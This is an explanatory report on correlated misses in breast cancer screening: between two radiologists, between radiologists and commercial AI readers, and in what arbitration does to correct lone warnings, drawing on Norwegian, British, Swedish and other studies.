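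A second reviewer therefore catches many of the misses on clear targets but fewer of those on faint ones. Norwegian and Dutch records show which lesions tend to be flagged by only one reader. In the 2009 Norwegian data, 24.9% of the cancers that only one reader flagged appeared solely as microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), compared with 17.7% of those that both flagged. In the Netherlands, the women whom only the second reader flagged had relatively more asymmetries and distortions of the breast tissue, and fewer distinct masses or microcalcifications.

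Studying the lesions on which two readers disagree reveals what readers find moderately difficult, but little about the programme's shared blind spots, the lesions that nearly all readers miss. If a fraction θ of readers would miss a lesion, two independent readers will disagree about it with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is highest when θ is 50%. If 95% of readers would miss it, two readers will disagree less than 10% of the time and both miss it 90% of the time.

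### Rare targets

In cancer screening, more than 99% of images show no cancer, and rarity alone makes people miss more targets. Kunar and colleagues describe the original demonstration, from 2005, in which volunteers looked for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

This seems to happen because people stop searching sooner, often before their eyes have reached the target, and demand stronger evidence before they say that something is there. Both habits make sense if the answer is nearly always no. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners have them too, and most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

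Radiologists miss many more cancers when cancer is rare among the images they read. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%.

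The rarity of cancer affects both readers in a pair, but it doesn't necessarily raise φ, the correlation between their misses. Suppose it raises every reader's miss rate from 12% to 30% on every cancer, and the misses remain independent. The joint miss rate then rises from 1.4% to 9%, more than sixfold, while φ stays at zero. An organisation that measured only the correlation between its reviewers would not notice the increase. The same could happen with people who review the output of an improving model, since they will find fewer errors over time and may start to miss a larger share of those that remain.

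Accounts differ on whether working in pairs helped in a 2007 experiment, in which two people searched the same X-ray images of luggage for rare weapons. Kunar and colleagues report a small reduction in misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the experiment among several failed attempts to improve detection. According to that paper, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

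Kunar and colleagues suspected that many misses in the luggage experiment happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. They let their own volunteers, who had no medical training, correct such mistakes. Each volunteer searched 1,000 mammograms, 20 of which had an image of a tumour pasted in. Volunteers working alone still missed about 7% of the tumours. When the researchers combined the answers of two volunteers who had worked in separate rooms, no tumour was missed by both members of a pair. Across 12 pairs and 240 tumours, we would expect about one to be missed by both if their misses were independent, so the result fits independence well.

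The first experiment always used the same tumour, however, and it was fairly easy to recognise. In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues used eight different masses, four cancerous and four benign. Individuals missed 17% of the cancers. If their misses had been independent, pairs would have missed 2.9%, or 7 of 240, but the actual pairs missed 14. That gives a φ of about 0.2, though this estimate rests on very few misses. Varying difficulty among the masses would produce this difference from the first experiment.

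People also miss more when they look for several things at once. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which people found more rare targets when different observers searched for different types than when one observer searched for all of them.

### Unexpected targets and shared training

Paying attention to one thing can make people miss another. Wolfe and colleagues recall an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which people watched a game between players in white and black shirts while someone in a black gorilla suit appeared among them. People following the white-shirted players were more likely to miss the gorilla than people following the black-shirted ones. The gorilla was equally visible to both groups, so the difference came from what they were looking for.

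In double reading, both readers normally have the same task. If one observer misses the gorilla because they are watching the white shirts, another observer given the same instruction is likely to miss it too. Shared training could also lead both readers to miss the same cancer, and blinding does not remove this effect.

The screening record cannot show how much of the correlation comes from training. Most radiologists may miss a lesion because it is faint to any human eye or because it differs from the examples they all learned from, and both causes would produce the same pattern of joint misses. To separate them, a programme would have to compare pairs from the same profession with mixed pairs on the same images. England would be a good place to do this, because the 360 readers in its large trial comprised 186 radiologists, 143 specially trained radiographers and 31 breast clinicians.

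### Do tired readers miss the same cases?

Fatigue is a plausible cause of joint misses because readers in England work through mammograms in batches. If both readers follow the same order and tire towards the end, two tired readers will see the last women's images. The protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* proposed that one reader start from the beginning of the batch and the other from the end, so that at least one reader would be fresh for each woman's images.

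*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of this trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to be read by the two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a relative increase of up to about 5% in cancers found. The two groups also had nearly the same rates of recall and of disagreement between readers.

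A typical batch had only 35 cases, which may be too few to tire anyone. The 2024 analysis of the same trial therefore looked at longer sessions, of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The readers' sensitivity did not fall during a session. They sped up from about 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds by the 200th, and they flagged fewer women, as the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Nearly all of this reduction was in false positives.

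Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast this with an observational study of 148 Norwegian radiologists, whose cancer detection fell by about 5% and false positives by 19% over the first 100 cases. They suggest that readers in both countries may have become more reluctant to flag cases as they went on, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway, where readers may have been balancing misses and false alarms differently. The Norwegian study did not include interval cancers and could not rule out that readers had set difficult cases aside for later.

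Laboratory results also suggest that fatigue plays a small role. In Kunar and colleagues' second experiment, each person read 1,000 images over about two hours. Reversing the order for half the pairs had no significant effect on misses. In the luggage research, volunteers said they felt less and less alert over 1,700 trials, but an objective test showed no decline in alertness.

The English readers could set their own pace and choose when to take breaks. Reviewers who must keep up with a machine's output may not have that freedom, so the trial is weaker evidence about them. It shows that when two readers can already manage their own fatigue, changing the order of work does not make their errors noticeably more independent.

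### What would a third reader add?

Data from two readers can only bound how many more cancers a third would catch. If the third reader's misses were independent of the first two readers' misses, the third would catch 83%, or about 137, of the estimated 165 visible cancers that two Norwegian radiologists both missed. If the misses are correlated, the number depends on why they are correlated.

If difficulty varies smoothly between cancers (following a beta distribution, a standard model for probabilities that differ between cases), a third reader would catch about 104 of the 165 cancers that the first two missed. If no radiologist would detect 2.8% of the visible cancers, and the rest are equally hard to detect, the third reader would catch about 61. Both models fit the two-reader counts exactly. The second reader finds one more cancer for every 1,200 women screened, while a third would find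 one more for every 4,700 under the first model or every 8,000 under the second.

In the Dutch region, the radiographers who took the mammograms acted almost as third readers, because they also noted whether they would recall the woman. If a radiographer had flagged a woman whom both radiologists had cleared, a supervising radiologist looked at her images again. Among the 99,013 screenings, this extra check led to 22 recalls and six more cancers detected, or about one cancer for every 16,500 screenings.

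That yield is lower than either model predicts, but the radiographers were not independent third readers. The two radiologists could see the radiographers' notes and act on them before the check. The six cancers are those the radiologists still did not recall, and the region recorded another 162 interval cancers over the next two years. Yet the check was efficient for its size, since 27% of its recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 20% of the radiologists' recalls.

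## Does AI miss the same cancers as radiologists?

AI misses most of the cancers that two radiologists miss, largely because many of those cancers were barely visible or not visible on the image. Among cancers that were probably visible, the overlap is much smaller, and AI flags some that both radiologists cleared. It also gives low scores to a few that both radiologists thought suspicious.

### A million Norwegian mammograms

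In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran Vara, a commercial AI system, on 1,017,208 Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021. Radiologists had already read the images in the usual blinded pairs, without AI. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 had appeared as interval cancers within two years.

The system gives each examination a suspicion score, so researchers can choose how many to flag. Flagging the top 3% allows a reasonable comparison, because the programme recalled 3.2% of the women.

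| | AI flagged | AI did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading found the cancer | 4,871 | 1,106 | 5,977 |
| Interval cancer | 344 | 1,468 | 1,812 |
| All | 5,215 | 2,574 | 7,789 |

The AI missed 18.5% of the cancers that double reading had found and 81.0% of those it had not. Hovda and colleagues do not report an error correlation, but their counts give a φ of about 0.56. If the misses were independent, about 599 cancers would have escaped both the AI and the programme. The actual number, 1,468, is 2.5 times as high. (The human side of this comparison is the whole programme, meaning two radiologists and the consensus meeting, so the result is not a correlation between AI and a single reader.)

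A looser threshold catches more cancers but does not reduce the correlation:

| Examinations flagged | Found cancers that AI missed | Interval cancers that AI missed | φ | Joint misses compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2,182 | 1,665 | 0.47 | 1.9 times |
| Top 3% | 1,106 | 1,468 | 0.56 | 2.5 times |
| Top 10% | 431 | 1,120 | 0.58 | 3.1 times |

With 10% of examinations flagged, the AI caught 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found but only 38% of the interval cancers.

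AI and radiologists also seem to find some of the same marks suspicious. Of the 344 interval cancers in the AI's top 3%, 118 (34%) had been flagged by at least one radiologist, compared with 19% of all interval cancers in the Norwegian records that Martiniussen and colleagues studied.

Both radiologists had cleared the other 226. To estimate how much reviewing such cases might help, Hovda and colleagues considered adding the AI's top 1% of examinations to those that radiologists had flagged for the consensus meeting. This would have raised the share of examinations discussed from 8.8% to 9.2%, or by roughly 4,000 examinations. Of the additional women, 96 later had an interval cancer, about one in 40, compared with one cancer found for every 15 cases actually discussed at the meetings. The radiologists at the meeting would still have had to recognise those 96 cancers.

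### How much of the overlap comes from invisible cancers?

As in the first count for pairs of radiologists, the table's joint misses include interval cancers that showed no sign on the image. The tumours' biology suggests that there were many of these. Among interval cancers that the AI scored in the lowest 70%, 39% were grade 3 and 19% were triple-negative, an aggressive subtype. Among those it scored in the top 3%, the shares were 25% and 7%. Tumours that neither radiologists nor AI noticed were thus more often fast-growing, and some probably grew after the screening.

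In the reviews behind the earlier estimate for pairs of radiologists, 20 to 25% of interval cancers showed signs on the screening image in hindsight. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found a somewhat higher share in a Swiss programme, 37 of 119 (31%).

The AI's successes are uncertain too. Hovda and colleagues had one AI score for each examination and no record of the location of what it flagged, so it may have flagged some women for a harmless mark elsewhere in the breast. Kelly and colleagues checked locations in their British study and found that, of the interval cancers Google's AI flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% but the exact lesion in only 58.1%.

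Hovda and colleagues cite a stricter test of the Vara system on 2,396 interval cancers. With the threshold set so that the AI cleared 99% of healthy women, it correctly located 103 cancers that radiologists had missed, or 4.3% of the total.

The calculation below estimates the Norwegian φ again, leaving out the invisible interval cancers and assuming that all the AI's correctly placed flags were on visible ones. The lower number of correct flags, 200, comes from applying the British 58.1% to the Norwegian count.

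| Interval cancers that were visible | AI flags on the right lesion | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 344 | about 0 |
| 22.5% | 200 | 0.20 |
| 31% | 344 | 0.14 |
| 31% | 200 | 0.31 |

The correlation between AI's misses and the programme's ranges from zero to about 0.3. For two radiologists, the correlation (φ) between their misses on visible cancers was roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so these records do not show that AI's misses are more independent of the programme's than one radiologist's are of another's.

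A second bias comes from how doctors confirm a cancer. If only the AI would have flagged a woman, nobody recalls her for tests, and her tumour enters the Norwegian table only if it is diagnosed as an interval cancer within two years. If radiologists find it at her next screening instead, it counts as a success for double reading. The table therefore leaves out some cancers that AI would have caught earlier.

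It also leaves out cancers that both AI and radiologists missed until the next round, so the effect on φ could be positive or negative. The effect appears small in the British data. Kelly and colleagues' figures give a φ of 0.67 between AI and the screening programme if we count only screen-detected and interval cancers, and 0.66 if we add those found at the next round. The results are close because the AI flagged about 25% of interval cancers and about 25% of next-round cancers. Neither count can include undiagnosed tumours.

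### What if AI replaced the second radiologist?

A more direct test is to pair the first radiologist with either a second radiologist or an AI, and compare the two pairs on the same images. Kelly and colleagues simulated this with their 115,973 women. The radiologist and AI flagged 231 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, and missed 40 that the two radiologists had flagged.

The first radiologist was the same in both pairs, so the AI alone flagged the 231 cancers and the second radiologist alone flagged the 40. From the published detection rates, we estimate that the first radiologist flagged about 874 cancers, the second added roughly 120, and the AI would have added roughly 310. Those 310 consist of about 80 of the second radiologist's 120 and the 231 that neither radiologist flagged.

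Some of that advantage came from flagging more women. The AI flagged 6.5% of them, compared with 5.5% for the first radiologist. Using it would have increased the number of cases sent to arbitration from 7,740 to 12,408, or about 24 more arbitrations for each additional cancer flagged. In four of the five services, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision, which may have made the two radiologists less independent than a blinded pair.

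Wrongly placed flags would reduce the benefit as well. If only 55% of the 231 flags were on the lesion, about 127 would remain, still about three times the 40 that the AI pair lost. Of the 231, 215 were invasive or high-grade, so most were not the low-risk tumours that raise concerns about overdiagnosis. Google researchers led this study of their company's system, so a replication by an outside group would be valuable.

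The 231 cancers were flagged before arbitration, and arbitrators could have dismissed some of them. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, made a much less favourable assumption in a similar simulation. They paired the first radiologist with an AI called Mia on 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary. When Mia and the first radiologist disagreed, the simulation used the original arbitrator's decision or, if there was none, the second radiologist's decision, which in those cases matched the first's.

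Under this rule, an AI warning had no effect if both radiologists had cleared the woman. The simulated pair could therefore miss cancers that the second radiologist had caught, but could not detect any that both radiologists had missed. In the British data, detection fell from 8.8 to 8.6 cancers per thousand women, whereas in Kelly and colleagues' simulation it rose by 18% to 20%. Much of the difference may come from how each simulation treated warnings that only AI raised, and detection in a real service would probably be between the two results.

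### Which cancers does each tend to miss?

The clearest disagreements in the Norwegian study are cancers that radiologists found and the AI ranked as low risk. Of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers, 107 were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores. In 40 of these, one radiologist had given a score of 1 and the other a 2, so the radiologists had barely flagged them either. But in 12, both radiologists had given a 3 or higher, and Hovda and colleagues think the AI should most likely have scored these higher.

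Twelve cancers in a million examinations is a small number, but they show that a model can give a low score to a case that is fairly obvious to two people. If a programme let this AI clear the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations without a human reading, the programme would miss all 107 cancers in that group, and its sensitivity would fall from 76.7% to 75.3%.

The low-scoring cancers also looked different from the high-scoring ones. These are the features of the invasive screen-detected cancers:

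| Feature on the mammogram | AI's lowest 70% | AI's top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry between the breasts | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| Mass with spikes radiating from it | 21.7% | 46.8% |
| Mass without spikes or calcifications | 31.3% | 15.3% |
| Calcifications alone | 1.2% | 11.9% |

AI may be useful alongside radiologists for detecting cancers visible only as microcalcifications. In readings by Norwegian radiologists, these cancers were overrepresented among those that one reader flagged and the other missed, but the AI rarely gave them a low score.

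van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked at disagreements one by one. They started with 1,829 examinations from earlier studies at six European institutions and selected 26 cancers on which another commercial AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 and a radiologist had missed 11. Fourteen radiologists then examined all 26 without knowing which was which.

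The cancers that AI had missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that a radiologist had missed. The 14 radiologists reported suspicious calcifications in 14% of their readings of the AI's misses and 29% of their readings of the human misses, although this difference was not statistically significant. They also more often rated the human misses as very likely malignant. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people had more often overlooked the lesion, while the AI had more often detected it but scored it below the threshold.

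The sample is too small to settle this. Ten of the 11 human misses came from one centre in Padua, and the 14 radiologists often disagreed about what they saw. A case also counted as a human miss if just one of several radiologists had cleared it, so these were not necessarily blind spots that radiologists share. But the size difference fits the larger studies. In Norway, invasive cancers in the lowest 70% of AI scores had a median diameter of 10 mm, against 13 mm in the top 3%. In Britain, the AI's advantage over human readers was greatest for lesions of 20 to 30 mm.

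Radiologists and AI may also disagree because they have different information. A radiologist usually compares a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which helps distinguish new asymmetries from old ones. Google's AI used only the four current images. It did particularly well on women attending screening for the first time, for whom radiologists had no earlier images either. It flagged 7.1% of these women, compared with 11.8% for the first radiologist. It also found slightly more cancers, though the difference in cancers found could be due to chance.

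Giving AI a woman's earlier images may not make much difference. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations made with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, in which adding earlier scans did not significantly change the AI's accuracy.

Equipment can affect AI and people differently too. In the British study, the AI flagged 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older machines and 10.9% of those imaged on its newer model. A programme that adds an AI reader because it makes different errors therefore has to watch for faults that its human readers would not have.

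### A test on cancers that two radiologists had missed

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tried to test AI on cancers that double reading had not caught. They collected 729 cancers from the Australian screening programme, all in women with an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had reported as normal. Expert radiologists compared the earlier and later images and sorted the cancers into three groups. About a quarter were "missed", meaning the cancer was visible on the earlier image and the original readers should have acted. Others had shown signs too slight to act on, and the rest had been invisible even in hindsight.

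Jiang and colleagues adapted two published AI models to Australian images and measured their sensitivity:

| Model | "Missed" cancers | Other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| GMIC | 83.0% | 89.5% |
| GLAM | 79.8% | 87.3% |

Both models failed to catch the "missed" cancers about 1.6 times as often as the others. GMIC, for example, caught 68.5% of the "missed" cancers and about 80% of the rest. The gap was wider before the adaptation.

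Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding AI to double reading might identify over 82% of the cancers that double reading now misses, but the results do not support such a high figure. GMIC also caught 89% of the cancers that had been invisible on the earlier images, which strongly suggests that the models read the later images, on which the programme had found the cancer. If so, the 83% measures how well AI detects a tumour that has had more time to grow.

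The test cases were also easier to learn from than ordinary screening. Half of the examinations used to adapt and test the models contained cancer, and the researchers knew of no interval cancers among the 729. Kelly and colleagues tested their AI on original images with a realistic proportion of healthy women, and it flagged only about 25% of interval and next-round cancers.

In the Australian data, some cancers were difficult for both people and models. GMIC caught 95.5% of cancers when two expert radiologists drew almost identical boxes around them, and 90.8% when the boxes matched poorly. Jiang and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of overall image texture that could barely tell missed cancers from normal mammograms, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models and people may therefore miss some of the same cancers because those images look normal.

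### How do human blind spots get into a model?

Training can add to this natural overlap. A mammography model learns from images labelled as cancer or normal, and those labels often depend on what radiologists noticed. Suppose radiologists tend to overlook a certain faint distortion. They do not recall a woman whose mammogram shows it, so she has no biopsy. Unless someone later links her image to a diagnosis, it enters the training set as normal. Training then penalizes the model more for flagging the distortion than for ignoring it, so the model learns to give it a low score.

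Case selection can have the same effect even if every label is correct. If developers collect cancers from the records of women whom a screening programme recalled, the model trains on few of the kinds that radiologists miss, and a test set from the same records will not reveal the resulting weakness.

Which cancers an AI misses also depends on its threshold. Mia's developers set its threshold to balance sensitivity and specificity on screen-detected cancers only, so they did not account for how many interval cancers a different threshold would catch.

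*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial system, and its results would fit inherited blind spots. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. So the system improved only on the cancers that radiologists find, not the ones they miss. However, invisible tumours could produce much the same pattern, because more training would not help the system detect them.

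Developers can avoid some of this overlap by using labels that do not come from the people whose judgment the model is meant to supplement. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the severity grade a radiologist would assign. Black patients reported more knee pain than others. The standard grades accounted for only 9% of that gap, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays contained signs related to pain that the standard grades did not capture, and a network trained to reproduce those grades would probably not have learned them.

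In mammography, a later diagnosis can serve the same purpose as the patient's own report. If a woman is diagnosed with cancer between screenings or at her next one, developers can relabel her earlier, apparently clear mammogram as a cancer case. This gives the model examples of cancers that radiologists missed, but also images in which no cancer was visible. A model trained on both may learn to predict which women are at risk without being able to locate a tumour. Experts can reduce that problem by marking the lesions that are visible in hindsight, although the labels then depend partly on what humans can see.

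### Do prospective trials confirm that AI adds something?

In a retrospective study, nobody acts on the AI's warnings. Prospective studies put AI into working clinics, where a warning can lead to a recall and a diagnosis. They have given it several different jobs, and only some of them test AI as an independent reader:

| Study | Women | What the AI does | Independent AI reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
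| MASAI, Sweden | 105,915, randomised | Decides whether one or two radiologists read, and marks suspicious areas for them | No |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 55,581, all read by two radiologists and AI | Reads as a third reader, with its answer hidden from the first two | Yes |
| PRAIM, Germany | 461,818, not randomised | Labels likely normal cases and warns radiologists who clear a suspicious one | No |
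| EDITH, UK, first AI group | About 220,000 planned, randomised | Replaces the second reader | Yes |
| EDITH, UK, second AI group | About 220,000 planned, randomised | Decides whether one or two people read, and shows them its assessment | No |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the MASAI trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per thousand women and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

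Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading, but the trial was not sized to show that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to a summary from the medical reference service epocrates.

These rates imply about 1.6 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.8 without. So the AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per thousand but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms before the next screening. That screening would have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm. About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity would have occurred even with no change in interval cancers, because finding more cancers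 at screening raises sensitivity by itself.

MASAI is strong evidence that AI-supported screening is safe and saves time. It is weaker evidence about whether AI and radiologists miss the same cancers, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks, which may have changed how they read the mammograms.

The ScreenTrustCAD study comes closest to answering this question. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent a case to the consensus meeting even if both had cleared it. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports that radiologists and AI together found 269 cancers among 55,581 women. At least one of the two radiologists had flagged 250 of them, and the AI had flagged 246.

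The AI therefore flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had cleared and missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged. One radiologist paired with AI flagged 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Unlike the 231 in the British simulation, these 19 were cancers that the consensus meeting acted on and doctors confirmed.

The same counts suggest that the AI tended to miss the same cancers as the radiologists. It flagged 227 of the 250 cancers that they flagged, or 91%. If its misses were independent of theirs, it would also have caught about 91% of the cancers they missed, and only about two cancers would have been missed by both. At the rate in MASAI's control group, about 100 interval cancers would follow among this many women. Even if triple reading prevented some of those, the total missed by both would be higher than two if just three of the rest had been visible on the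 screening mammograms.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (PRAIM) reports on the Vara system's use in Germany. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. They found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with it and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment, while recall rates were similar. The AI and non-AI groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. The system warned radiologists only after they had cleared an image it had classified as suspicious, so the result depends on how they responded to warnings as well as on what the AI detected.

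The British EDITH trial will compare an independent AI reader with a second human on a much larger scale. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registration, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to standard double reading, AI as the second reader, or AI triage. In the triage group, one person reads the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones. These readers can all see the AI's assessment, and a very high score always leads to arbitration. Each centre uses one AI product, and a separate study near the end will compare the products on the same images.

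According to its registration, the trial was due to enrol its first participants in May 2026, but CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch on 23 November. By 4 December, the NHS had started recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

EDITH's main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will consider an AI method a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per thousand women, and will accept up to two more recalls per thousand. They will do their first analysis before they have data on interval cancers, and their final one after the women have had a second screening or more than three years of follow-up. If recruitment ends in November 2028, as registered, the full count of cancers missed by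 both AI and radiologists will not be available before the end of 2031.

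## What happens to a correct warning when reviewers disagree?

When one reader flags a mammogram and the other clears it, the warning usually leads to further tests only if an arbitrator upholds it. Arbitrators dismiss most of these lone warnings, usually correctly, but some of the women they send home turn out to have cancer. Arbitrators also dismiss correct warnings from AI. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had British arbitrators judge an AI reader's flags, and the arbitrators dismissed most of the additional cancers the AI had flagged.

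### What arbitration gains and loses

A programme could keep every correct warning by recalling every woman whom either reader flags. In the Norwegian records that Martiniussen and colleagues studied, this would have raised the recall rate from 4.1% to 10.3% of women. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 394 of the 30,242 women the meetings dismissed, before or at the next screening. Recalling them all would have meant about 77 extra recalls per cancer, even if every cancer had already been detectable. Among the women the meetings did recall, about one in 6.5 had cancer.

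The meetings dismissed the warnings for 75% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 23% of those whom both had flagged. The difference is reasonable, since cancer was rarer among the recalled women with one flag (8%) than among those with two (21%).

Arbitrators elsewhere also recall most of the women with cancer whose cases they see. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, reports that arbitrators recalled 91.2% of these women and cleared 52.5% of the healthy women whose cases they saw. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reports that third readers in one English service recalled 27% of 5,635 arbitrated cases and found 128 cancers, 3.6% of all the cancers the service found over two screening rounds.

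### Cancers among the dismissed women

The 117 interval cancers in dismissed women made up 12.8% of the Norwegian total. After adjustment for age and for whether it was a first screening, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high in dismissed women as in women whom both readers had cleared. The odds of a cancer at the next screening were 2.8 times as high. Interval cancers that followed a dismissal were no less serious than those that followed clearance by both readers. Their median diameter was 20 mm, compared with 19 mm, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 40%.

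The earlier Norwegian study, *Screening-detected breast cancers*, also found 117 interval cancers after 40,312 dismissed screenings, but these made up only 6.5% of all interval cancers. Part of the difference is that reviewers at the meetings dismissed suspicions for 6.2% of the women screened in the later period, compared with 3.9% in the earlier one.

The higher odds show that the dismissed warnings contained some information about cancer, but not that most dismissals were wrong. Of the 27,008 women dismissed after a lone warning, 340 (1.3%) were diagnosed with cancer within about two years. Some of those cancers may have been unrelated to the warning, since women with two clear readings developed cancer at a rate that would produce about 147 cases in a group that size. The remaining 193 or so are a better guide to how many the warnings might have predicted. Even in those cases, a reader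 may have flagged a harmless mark when the tumour was elsewhere or not yet visible.

Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021), in *Does arbitration work?*, checked whether arbitrators at an English hospital trust had dismissed correct warnings. They traced 829 women whom arbitrators had returned to routine screening. Thirteen were later found to have cancer in the breast that a reader had flagged, two between screenings and 11 at the next screening. When the unit reviewed the earlier images, it could not detect either of the two cancers found between screenings, and it saw minimal signs of only one of the other 11. They concluded that dismissal had been correct in the vast majority of cases. However, the unit was reviewing its own decisions, and its reviewers might have had the same blind spots as its arbitrators.

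### AI in place of the second reader

Warren and colleagues tested how arbitration affects AI warnings, an effect that earlier simulations had to assume. They used mammograms from 45,602 women screened at two London centres, with the original readers' decisions and 39 months of follow-up. For each woman, they paired the first human reader's opinion with the second human reader's, and separately with that of Google's AI.

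One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader in the pair flagged. Two people from a group of 22 accredited readers judged each of these cases together. They looked at the woman's current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the first reader's notes, along with either the second reader's notes or a copy of the images on which the AI had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. The software did not display a score for the boxes. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, and the group's training in interpreting it consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 example cases.

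The table shows the share of cancers that at least one member of each pair flagged, and the share of women with cancer who would have been recalled after arbitration.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
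| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the person and AI had flagged 473 cancers, 70 more than the two people. Arbitration cut that lead to nine, 356 against 347, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the AI's advantage had been in interval and next-round cancers, which screening might have found earlier. The person and AI had flagged 124 of these and the two people 51, but the arbitrators upheld only 31 of the 124 and 21 of the 51.

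The arbitrators were very effective at dismissing false alarms. They cleared about 3,900 healthy women whom the person or the AI had flagged, which raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. But the number of arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. It rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Total reading time would still have fallen by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. So replacing the second reader with AI saved a good deal of work without a measurable loss of accuracy, but it did not lead to earlier detection.

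Arbitrators' decisions also vary. The centres had originally recalled all 352 women with screen-detected cancers, but when the study's arbitrators judged the same human readers' opinions again, they would not have recalled 26 of them. Part of this difference may have arisen because no decision in the experiment affected a patient. But one pair of arbitrators may also reject a correct warning that another pair would accept.

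### The 93 overruled warnings

In 93 women with cancer, the AI had recommended a recall and the arbitrators overruled it. Thirteen of these were screen-detected cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of the women, so Warren and colleagues could check what the AI had marked:

| AI's marks | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
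| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |

Xi and Golden (2026) describe the study for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* and write that the arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the AI in all 93 cases. That is too harsh on the arbitrators in the cases of the 36 women in the last row. An arbitrator who sees a box around harmless tissue is right to reject it, even if the woman has a cancer elsewhere. Further tests might have found that cancer, but largely by luck.

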